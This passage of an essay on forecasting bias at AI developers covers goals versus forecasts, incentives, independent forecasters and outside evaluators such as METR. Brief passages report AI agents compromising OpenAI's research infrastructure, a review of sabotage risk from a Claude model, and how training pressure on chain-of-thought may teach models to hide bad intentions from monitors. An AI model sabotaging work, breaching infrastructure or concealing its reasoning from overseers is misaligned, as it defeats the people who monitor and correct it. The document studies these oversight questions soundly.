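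The September date turned out well, and a colleague who had given it a 20% chance should learn from that, but how much depends on what "intern" meant in 2025. Pachocki had spoken of interns that could "meaningfully accelerate" researchers, and the new figures support that. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East had also reported that the intern was supposed to handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments, which the 2026 definition does not require. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it shows how much the verdict depends on the definition, and OpenAI both chose the definition and judged the result.

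OpenAI also set a safety goal in July 2023. It formed a team called Superalignment and gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned. In its 2026 announcement, OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI systems that fully take over the work of improving themselves, and that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace with capabilities.

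One success and one apparent failure are too little evidence to conclude that developers meet capability goals more reliably than safety goals. But an inventory should list the two cases together, because someone planning for March 2028 needs a forecast for the safety work as well as for the automated researcher.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic told the White House in a submission that "powerful AI", which it defined by four properties, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic summarised this as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The summary turned a possibility into an expectation and cut most of 2027 from the window. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance can honestly write "could emerge as soon as", but "expect" suggests a chance of more than 50%. Anthropic also predicted in the submission, without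 hedging, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. An inventory would need a separate entry for each of these three statements, with its own date and strength.

In early December 2026, the shortest of the three windows is still open. The most demanding of the four properties is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. This now looks realistic in mathematics, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, but "most disciplines" also has to include fields such as biology and engineering. Powerful AI should also be able to work by itself for hours, days or weeks, and ask for help when needed. OpenAI's research agents come close, although people still have to steer them often. The remaining properties are using every interface that people use for digital work, and controlling laboratory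 equipment and robots through digital connections. For the robots, a generous judge might accept one successful demonstration, while a strict judge would want reliable performance.

The forecast therefore looks much better than it did to most experts in 2025. Whether it comes true by early 2027 may depend on who judges it, because Anthropic's definition doesn't specify how many disciplines count as "most" or how reliable the systems must be.

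### Have interested forecasters been too bullish?

The record of AI forecasts does not support a general rule that anyone who gains from fast progress will predict too much of it, though people reading the inventory may assume one.

Early forecasts of AI did poorly, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that vague targets such as "machine intelligence" may be why. It describes one exception, which had a precise target. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the curve of the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would pass Garry Kasparov's level in 1997.

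Recent forecasts usually have precise targets, and many have underestimated AI progress. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports their results on the 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI test results, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

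The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

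Epoch AI, a research group, scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. These forecasters were well suited to testing how enthusiasm affects forecasts, because most had some professional or academic experience with AI and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
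| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

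The forecasters were close on two of the five AI tests, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected them later.

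Many respondents to the cybersecurity question reasoned that developers would avoid reporting a high score because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI suspects that this was one of two main reasons why their forecasts were too low, though that is partly guesswork because it had explanations from only a few dozen people. Still, the miss illustrates the danger of adjusting a number to offset someone else's supposed motives. It is safer to use the inventory to decide which estimates need a second forecaster or another test.

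Neither of these exercises compared AI companies' staff with outsiders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because its 339 experts include technical staff at leading AI companies. Industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the small differences between the groups were rarely statistically significant. The industry group isn't limited to developers' own employees, but the result is still evidence that working in the industry doesn't greatly inflate forecasts.

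The heads of the leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029, while the average panel member gave a 23% chance to the "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. The leaders' financial stake could explain this gap, but so could their access to unreleased models, or the fact that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to start or join such companies. The form of the question may also account for part of the gap. The leaders made flat predictions in public, whereas the panel gave probabilities in a survey, and flat predictions bring out more wishful thinking than probabilities do.

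So far, events have fit the leaders' forecasts better than the panel expected. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, so the event happened more than 13 years before the deadline. A 60% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the quarter of experts who gave less than 30% score worse than 0.49.

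The panel's short-term forecast was also cautious. The evaluation organisation METR measures the longest software tasks that AI models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take humans. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the best model would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts' median date for AGI, under a demanding definition, was 2050.

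A developer that had discounted every forecast of rapid capability progress since 2022 would probably have been less accurate and less prepared for dangerous models. This doesn't prove that forecasters with a stake in the answer reason well, because anyone who always predicts rapid progress will score well in years of rapid progress. The resolved questions also concern what models can do, what they earn and how people see them, not whether a developer's safeguards are ready on time. A good record on capabilities is therefore little evidence about the other two rows of the inventory.

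### When the goal changes the outcome

Goals affect what happens, which is a sensible objection to separating them from forecasts. Gordon Moore noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was following a regular curve. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount, the curve predicted progress so well that the semiconductor industry's association later wrote it into a formal technology roadmap. After that, a forecaster who ignored the industry's goal would have left out part of the evidence. Altman similarly called the two dated goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, which presumably made success more likely.

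Forecasters can allow for this by making conditional forecasts, which give the chance of an event if the developer follows a certain plan. Suppose the 40% chance that the filter will be ready by 1 March assumes six engineers, and that with ten engineers the chance would be 65%. The manager can now see what the extra four would buy. If there is a 30% chance that he will approve them, the overall forecast is

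0.30 × 65% + 0.70 × 40% = 47.5%.

In general, a forecaster multiplies the chance of success under each plan by the chance that the developer will follow that plan, then adds the results. The goal affects the forecast by making some plans more likely. A forecaster can treat a target date the same way, by estimating the chance that a team will finish by 1 March with and without that deadline. If the estimates are 40% and 35%, the deadline raises the chance of success by five percentage points. A manager who copies the target into the forecast column treats success as certain, and so in effect claims that the deadline raises the chance by 65 points, from 35% to 100%.

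A developer deciding whether to expand a team from six engineers to ten needs an answer to "How likely is success if we decide today to add four engineers?" The correct answer to "How likely is success if we end up with ten engineers?" might be low even if the extra engineers help. Managers often add engineers because a project is in trouble, so projects that end up with ten may be late more often than projects with six. Even with the first question, the developer will see the result of only the plan it chooses, so it can't directly check the forecast for the other.

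A forecast's conditions should include interruptions as well as resources. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, less than two months before the target date for the research intern. A forecast from October 2025 would have been more useful with separate probabilities for a year with a safety pause and a year without one. Staff deciding whether to order a pause would then already have had an estimate of how much it would lower the chance of meeting the target.

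### The case for optimism

Others defend hopeful forecasts because optimism can help people perform. A team that believes it has a 90% chance of finishing on time may work harder than one that believes it has 40%, and may persist after a failed test. Confidence also attracts money and staff, which improve the team's actual chances of success. A gloomy forecast can drive engineers to a project that seems more likely to succeed.

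This argument has some merit, especially in research, where few people would start on the hardest problems if they judged the odds dispassionately. The paper-folding experiment offers less support, because the reward raised people's hopes much more than their speed, but the task was too short to rule out that confidence helps over months of difficult work.

A developer can also get much of the benefit from an ambitious goal without changing its forecast. OpenAI told the public that it might "totally fail" to build an AI research intern, and still announced success on schedule. One case can't show that expressing doubt did no harm, but it shows that a company can work hard toward a goal it admits it may miss.

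Optimism is useful, if at all, to the people who do the work. Engineers who believe in the filter may build a better one, but the executive who decides on the release can't improve it by believing in it. If she is too hopeful, an attacker's victims will bear the consequences of her mistake. She can let the engineers stay confident and base her decision on someone else's forecast.

Under this arrangement, engineers who learn that the official forecast is 40% may lose heart, but if the developer hides it, they lose information they need. Conditional forecasts may make the number easier to accept, because a team that learns four more engineers would raise its chances from 40% to 65% knows what to ask for.

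## Choosing who forecasts, whom they report to and how they are paid

An executive who doesn't want to rely on the filter's builders for a forecast can ask people further from the project. They gain less from a hopeful answer, but they also know less about the work.

### Five distances from the project

The table starts with the people closest to the filter. A developer can influence the answer in every row, even the last.

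| Who forecasts | What this removes | What information it loses | How the developer can still influence the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project team | Nothing | Nothing | Launch bonuses, computing power, loyalty to colleagues |
| A separate team under the same executive | Attachment to the team's own plan | Daily detail, such as who is about to resign | The executive who wants the launch sets the team's pay and budget |
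| A risk function that reports to the board | That executive's power over pay and jobs | Problems that project staff don't report | Staff own shares; company leaders may pick the members or overrule them |
| Hired outside forecasters | Shares and careers in the company | Almost everything confidential | The company writes the questions, decides what to publish and may or may not hire them again |
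| Outside evaluators with inside access | Most financial ties, if they take no payment | Whatever a small team can't find in a few weeks | The company can end the access or restrict what they publish |

Engineers can write down what they know about a project for someone else, who then sets the probability. They may know, for example, that a tester almost broke the filter last week and that the only colleague who understands the training code leaves in April. But engineers who want the launch to go ahead may leave out bad news, so the forecaster should be able to read the test results herself and talk to the engineers without their manager present.

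Being an outsider doesn't by itself make a forecaster accurate. Observers in the planning-fallacy research were too pessimistic about how soon other people would finish their tasks. Superforecasters had no obvious stake in whether AI won a mathematics medal, but their forecasts were further off than the experts'.

### How one electronics firm reorganised its forecasts

INSEAD's *Making the crowd wiser* recounts that the sales, operations and finance departments of a consumer-electronics company, which the researchers who studied it call Leitax, each produced a different forecast. Departments often have reasons to disagree. A sales team that fears running out of stock gains from a high forecast of demand, while staff who are responsible for unsold goods gain from a low one.

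*Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2009) describes how Leitax changed its forecasting process. Some of the bias in its earlier forecasts was intentional and came from incentives and internal power, while the rest came from unnoticed gaps in information and procedure. Leitax created an independent group to run the forecasting. The group collected the company's assumptions about prices, promotions and new products in one package. Different departments used it to make separate forecasts, then met to agree on a single figure. On the company's own measure, accuracy rose from 58% in the summer of 2002 to 88% by the autumn of 2003.

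Oliva and Watson write that the group's main job was managing the process rather than generating the forecasts directly. Leitax therefore kept the departments' knowledge but took away their control of the final number. The shared package also had a statistical advantage because, as INSEAD explains, averaging works well when the experts have roughly the same information.

This is a before-and-after study of one company, with no comparison firm that kept the old system. Leitax changed its meetings, information and organisation at about the same time, so nobody can say how much the independent group contributed. Companies also tend to reform their forecasting after a bad period, when some improvement is likely anyway. Oliva and Watson also warn that a new system creates biases of its own.

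A developer could still copy the arrangement with little effort. A coordinator outside the project would give the engineers, the testers and the sales team the same test results and staffing plan, and collect a probability from each. If the sales team says 80% and the testers say 30%, she knows they disagree about something other than the facts she gave them.

### Governments that forecast their own budgets

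A finance ministry that predicts strong growth can promise new spending without raising taxes. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual outcomes and found that the forecasts were, on average, too optimistic at every horizon.

| Years ahead | Growth forecast too high by (percentage points) | Budget balance forecast too high by (% of GDP) |
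|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Two | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Three | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The American and British budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP three years ahead, roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits, so both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear. Frankel thinks that distant forecasts leave more room for wishful thinking because the future is less certain. Bad luck must also explain part of the pattern, because many of the three-year European figures cover only 2001 to 2009, and the recession at the end of that period made honest forecasters look too optimistic as well.

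Rules can make the bias worse. Euro members are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and Frankel found that their two-year budget forecasts were more overoptimistic than other countries' by about 0.9% of GDP. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable at one and three years, and the extra bias appeared mainly in booms. He concludes that political leaders met their targets by adjusting their forecasts rather than their policies. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up by Frankel and Jesse Schreger, reports that every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro governments with deficits above 3% predicted that they would fall back within the limit. Private forecasters, who had no rule to satisfy, did not do this.

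AI developers' safety policies contain similar thresholds. If crossing one means months of extra work, staff have a reason to predict that a model will stay just below it.

Proving that the rule caused the bias is harder. Italy and other Mediterranean countries, which struggled most to qualify for the euro, also had the largest biases in several studies, and their ministries might have been optimistic without any rule. Frankel found that in the five years before countries joined, their growth forecasts were already too high but their budget forecasts showed no such bias, which is some evidence that the rule mattered.

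Frankel presents Chile as a model solution. Since 2000, two panels of experts have estimated how far the economy is from its long-run trend and what price copper, the country's main export, will fetch in the medium term. The government must base its budget on those estimates. Chile's official forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance at one year. Frankel credits the panels for this. However, those averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for only the last ten of those years. Copper prices also rose steeply from 2003, which would have made almost any earlier budget look cautious. Canada's budget forecasts also became pessimistic between 1994 and 2004, perhaps because the government feared missing its balanced-budget target.

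Lars Jonung and Martin Larch argued for independent forecasts in 2006. According to Frankel's summary of their results, governments in the European Union tended to overestimate growth when planning their budgets, by about 0.6 percentage points a year in Italy. The United Kingdom was the exception, although its Treasury made its own forecasts until the country set up an independent budget office in 2010. Apparently a ministry can forecast growth without much bias if it has no strong incentive to skew the forecast in its own favour.

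Comparing two forecasters of the same economy gives better evidence, because differences between countries can't explain the result. Frankel cites a 2000 study that found the White House's budget office forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Federal Reserve or the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress. In Japan, official growth forecasts made 16 months ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high and significantly less accurate than private ones. The independent forecasters may have been more skilled, but the results agree with the comparisons between countries.

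Politicians can also manipulate an independent body through its assumptions. Frankel describes how American politicians passed tax cuts with false expiry dates while publicly promising to extend them. The Congressional Budget Office had to assume the cuts would expire, so it forecast only a limited loss of revenue. A developer could do the same by telling an outside forecaster to assume a team of ten engineers when it intends to fund only six. The forecaster's best defence is to state the assumption next to her forecast and estimate how likely it is to hold.

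### The Pentagon's second estimate

The US Department of Defense has had a group of independent cost estimators since 1972. Congress later barred the Secretary of Defense from approving full development or production of a major weapon without considering an independent estimate, though the Secretary does not have to adopt it.

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on Future Combat Systems, a planned network of army vehicles, drones and sensors. The Army estimated the cost at $160.7 billion, while independent estimators put it between $203 billion and $234 billion. The Army stood by its own figure. The Defense Department cancelled the programme in 2009, so neither estimate could be checked against a final cost.

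Researchers at RAND, led by Obaid Younossi, found in the same year that cost growth during weapons development had stayed high for three decades, with no significant improvement. Independent estimators were at work for nearly all of that time. Costs might have grown even more without them, but there is no comparison case to test this. Still, the record suggests that having an independent estimate may not be enough to change decisions. An executive who rejects an independent forecast should at least have to write down her own probability and her reasons, so that somebody can later compare her forecast with the independent one.

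### Paying people to lie

Michael Jensen argued in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that tying bonuses to targets corrupts a company's budgets, because managers negotiate easy targets and then do whatever it takes to reach them. In one of his examples, a heavy-equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to a warehouse in the Netherlands and completed them there, at extra expense, so that managers could record the sales in time. Jensen relies on reasoning and business cases like this one, without a controlled comparison.

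Suppose the team lead gets $20,000 if the filter is ready by whatever date she forecasts. She privately gives it a 40% chance of being ready by 1 March, 50% by 20 April and 85% by 1 July.

| Date she forecasts | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 40% | $8,000 |
| 20 April (her honest median) | 50% | $10,000 |
| 1 July | 85% | $17,000 |

The forecaster gains $7,000 on average by adding ten weeks to her forecast. If the developer instead gives computing power to the teams with the earliest dates, she gains by forecasting 1 March. In both cases, the executive can't learn from her forecast what she believes.

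Jensen proposes a bonus that rises at a constant rate with results, regardless of the target. For example, the developer might pay the team lead $1,000 for each week the filter arrives before 1 October, whatever anyone predicted. She can then forecast honestly without reducing her bonus. But in safety work, a bonus for speed rewards her for calling the filter ready too early, so someone else has to decide when it is ready. The bonus also gives her more reason to want an early date, which may make her forecast too optimistic, as the prize for speed did in the paper-folding experiment.

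The simplest rule is that anyone whose forecast informs a safety decision should receive no bonus that depends on what they predict or on whether the prediction comes true. This rules out bonuses for launches and for meeting dates.

Bonuses for accuracy are a partial exception, because they are reasonably safe for a forecaster who can't affect the result, though they do little to remove wishful thinking. But a team lead could report a 5% chance of finishing the filter by March and then take her time. If she misses the date, her Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025, where a perfect score is 0. The same objection applies to letting project staff bet on their own project in a prediction market.

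Shares are harder to deal with. Employees of AI companies usually own some, and a successful launch can be worth far more to them than any bonus. A developer could pay its risk staff in cash, or have them sell their shares on a schedule fixed long in advance, though it may then struggle to recruit staff. If it does neither, it should disclose their shareholdings next to the forecast. Promotion matters too, because a forecaster who hopes to join the product team next year has a reason to please it.

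### Reporting lines at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff to advise them on whether safeguards are sufficient. The leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

The leader who makes the final decision sometimes has good reasons to release a model against the forecasting group's advice, but she should not press the group to change its forecast. If she writes, "The group gives this safeguard a 60% chance of holding, and I am going ahead anyway," the board has an honest record that it can question. If she asks the group to reconsider until it says 90%, the board won't see that they disagreed.

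A team under an executive also lasts only as long as the executive wants it. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. When its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, OpenAI closed it and moved the other members to different teams. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready. He left partly because of limits on what he could publish and because it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He chose to go, so the closure doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to silence anyone, but it does show how easily a company can lose such a team.

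Frankel suggests laws to protect budget panels from dismissal, as many countries protect their central bank governors. A company's board could protect its risk team without legislation by appointing the team's head for a fixed term, approving the team's budget itself and requiring a published explanation before anyone closes the team.

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team checks the company's safety arguments. The team reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report which argued that there was very little risk of the company's Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the team's review. Sharing an internal review with an outsider is useful because employees can see almost everything, and it is harder for a company to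 bury their objections once an outsider has read them.

### Hiring forecasters

An early example is Google DeepMind, which commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre, a British forecasting group, to predict when AI models would reach certain results on tests for abilities such as deception and hacking. Mary Phuong and colleagues published the tests in March 2024 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Anyone who later ran the tests could check the forecasts against the results.

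Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, relies on early-warning tests, which staff are supposed to run often enough to notice a dangerous ability before it fully develops. A test shows what a model can do now, so the developer still needs a forecast of how many months it has to prepare a safeguard.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise that assessed the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers' intentions. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, a level of access that hired forecasters rarely get.

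### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

The 2025 review shows why it helps to have an outsider ask questions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, and anyone checking its reasoning for warning signs will miss them. Anthropic first answered that its training had applied a negligible amount of such pressure. After METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The first answer could easily have been an honest mistake,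 but it might have stayed in the report if METR had not followed up.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic allowed this and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions of how its models would perform, partly so that surprises would stand out.

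The terms have varied a good deal from one piece of work to the next.

| Work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one staff interview | Check it before publication under a confidentiality agreement; it changed nothing |
| Review of the misalignment section of a risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Veto it or redact any part; it did neither |
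| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact anything non-public; it redacted most of the key evidence |
| Terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Redact only within narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto |

A company's veto over publication can do harm even if it is never used, because reviewers may soften a conclusion to get it published. If the company does block a review, people who never knew about the review won't notice that it is missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed Anthropic's veto at the top of their text. They said they had made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but had not altered any conclusion. They expected different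 terms in future.

Anthropic had announced such terms five days earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic may redact information including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

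METR published its largest assessment so far under broader terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, worked inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, until 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

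That reason is plausible, but a reader still can't check the reasoning. The best substitute is a list of what is missing, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It has also used its right to comment on smaller redactions. Reviewing an Anthropic report on the Claude Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) noted that one of five redactions was labelled as protecting intellectual property but covered commercially sensitive information that was not intellectual property.

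METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks can't dismiss those examiners.

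I think the point about revocable access is the hardest to answer. Friendships are the most difficult influence to remove, because the people who understand these models mostly know one another. METR's published disagreement is evidence that it can resist the pressure, at least on a question where it still judged the risk to be low, but nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

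### Legal duties

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to make forecasts about their own models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must write a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers, and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model beyond the highest tier that their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other developers. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

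The Code lets the developer decide who makes this estimate, but it requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing the company's risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. In the filter example, the board could oversee risk management, the executive in charge of the launch could manage the risk, a separate risk team could monitor it, and an internal or outside auditor could provide the assurance. The estimate would fit best with the risk team, because if the executive made it, she would be forecasting her own success.

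Signatories also promise to give risk assessors enough independence, and suitable incentives, to encourage unbiased assessment. The Code doesn't specify these incentives, so a regulator would have to argue that paying a risk assessor a bonus for launching a model breaks the promise. Developers must also have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless they can show that a model is at least as safe as an earlier one, or they search early and find no one qualified.

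American states have concentrated on disclosure and audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but not to give those assessors any particular access. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with accountants, the auditors will have the same reason as hired forecasters to keep the client happy.

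## Asking for forecasts in ways that limit the bias

The wording of a question can bias a forecast even when the forecaster has no bonus at stake and no executive to please. For example, "We're aiming for 1 March. Will the filter be ready?" reveals the answer the manager hopes for and allows only a yes or a no. Better ways of asking take little effort, but the evidence for them is uneven, and researchers have barely tested some of the popular ones.

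### Wording the question

The best-supported change is to ask for a probability, because wishes affect yes-or-no predictions more than likelihood judgments. A coordinator might ask, "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the filter will pass its tests by 1 March?" rather than asking for a yes or no and then a degree of confidence. *Not by desire alone* (Russo and Corbin, 2016) used the two-step format with 708 American baseball fans, who picked the winner of a game involving their favourite team and then rated their confidence in the pick from 50% to 100%. A fan who picked his team but gave it only a 45% chance could not report that figure.

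Fans who received no other treatment put their own team's chances an average of 15.1 percentage points above statistical models' estimates, even though the instructions told them to name the team they believed would win, regardless of what they wanted. A reminder to be objective is therefore not enough. Some of the gap probably came from misjudgment unrelated to their wishes, since fans of both teams overrated the Yankees' chances relative to the models when the Yankees played the Rangers.

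The coordinator can also ask half of the forecasters for the chance that the filter will be ready and the other half for the chance that it will be late. If both groups say 60%, the wording is affecting their answers, and she shouldn't rely on either one.

### Asking before anyone mentions a preference

Russo and Corbin mainly wanted to know whether the order of the questions matters. Some fans said which team they wanted to win before they predicted the result, and others predicted first. The order by itself made no difference. The bias was 14.6 points when fans stated their preference first and 15.5 points when they predicted first.

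The order of the questions mattered only after an unusual exercise. Some fans spent three minutes trying to explain why most people now reject the prejudices of a century ago, although people themselves have hardly changed. Earlier research had shown that this puzzle makes people more eager for their beliefs to be consistent. The fans then read about the evolution of the horse for three minutes, a delay meant to strengthen the effect. Among these fans, the bias was 18.6 points for those who named their preferred team first and 6.2 points for those who made their prediction first. Russo and Corbin think that people who want consistency fit their forecast to whatever they have just considered, whether their own wish or the facts of the game. The group with the smallest bias had only 78 fans, and few companies will have their engineers do such an exercise before every forecast.

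A better reason to ask for the forecast first is that a target date acts as an anchor, like the listing price in the experiment with estate agents. The coordinator can leave out the target date and ask the team lead for the dates by which she has a 10%, a 50% and an 85% chance of finishing. Her answers also give a rough chance of finishing by 1 March. This works best with people who haven't heard the target, which in most companies rules out the project team.

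### Collecting answers in private

An engineer who says in a meeting that the filter will probably be late may sound as if she doesn't care about the launch. *Social Perception of Forecasters* (Stavrova, 2019) tested whether people draw such conclusions. In one experiment, 296 Dutch students read about a legal expert who predicted that a new surveillance law would or would not come into force. They rated his support for the law at 5.8 out of 9 if he expected it to come into force and 3.6 if he didn't, although they knew nothing else about his views.

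Stating a preference openly didn't fully protect a forecaster either. Another group read about Jack, who supported a political party and approved of its programme. Readers thought he identified with the party less, and wanted it to win less strongly, when he rated its chances as very slim than when he rated them as very good. The differences were under one point on the nine-point scale.

In a third experiment, which used 28 predictions, people inferred the most about a forecaster's wishes when some people wanted the outcome and others didn't, as with an election result. They inferred little from predictions about a cure for cancer, which nearly everyone wants. A model launch is more like an election if the sales team wants it and some of the safety staff dread it. Stavrova suggests that analysts who make gloomy forecasts may seem disloyal and lose their jobs, and that analysts who expect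 this may keep quiet.

The study did not test whether collecting forecasts privately makes them more accurate, so that is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The coordinator asks each person for a written probability and reasons before any meeting. She then circulates the numbers and reasons without names and lets people revise their answers privately. She keeps a list of who gave each forecast so that she can score them later. In a team of five, colleagues may easily guess who gave the 10% forecast, so she might include people from other teams or circulate only the median and the range. These steps don't help if the coordinator reports to the manager who wants the launch.

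### Starting from past projects

The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is the outside view, which means basing a forecast on how similar past cases turned out. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) credits the term to Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Bent Flyvbjerg turned the approach into a procedure, called reference-class forecasting, for large construction projects.

Suppose a team expects to need eight weeks to build a tool that flags suspicious accounts. The coordinator first chooses a reference class, such as the company's last ten safety tools of similar size. She does this before looking at how late each one was, so that she can't select the cases that suit her. For each project, she divides the time it took by the team's first estimate, so one that took twelve weeks instead of six gets a ratio of 2.0. In order, the ten ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.25, 1.4, 1.6,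 1.75, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5. She then applies them to the new eight-week estimate.

| Past projects that finished | Within this multiple of their estimate | Equivalent for an eight-week estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1.0 | 8 weeks |
| 5 of 10 | 1.5 (halfway between 1.4 and 1.6) | 12 weeks |
| 8 of 10 | 2.0 | 16 weeks |
| 10 of 10 | 3.5 | 28 weeks |

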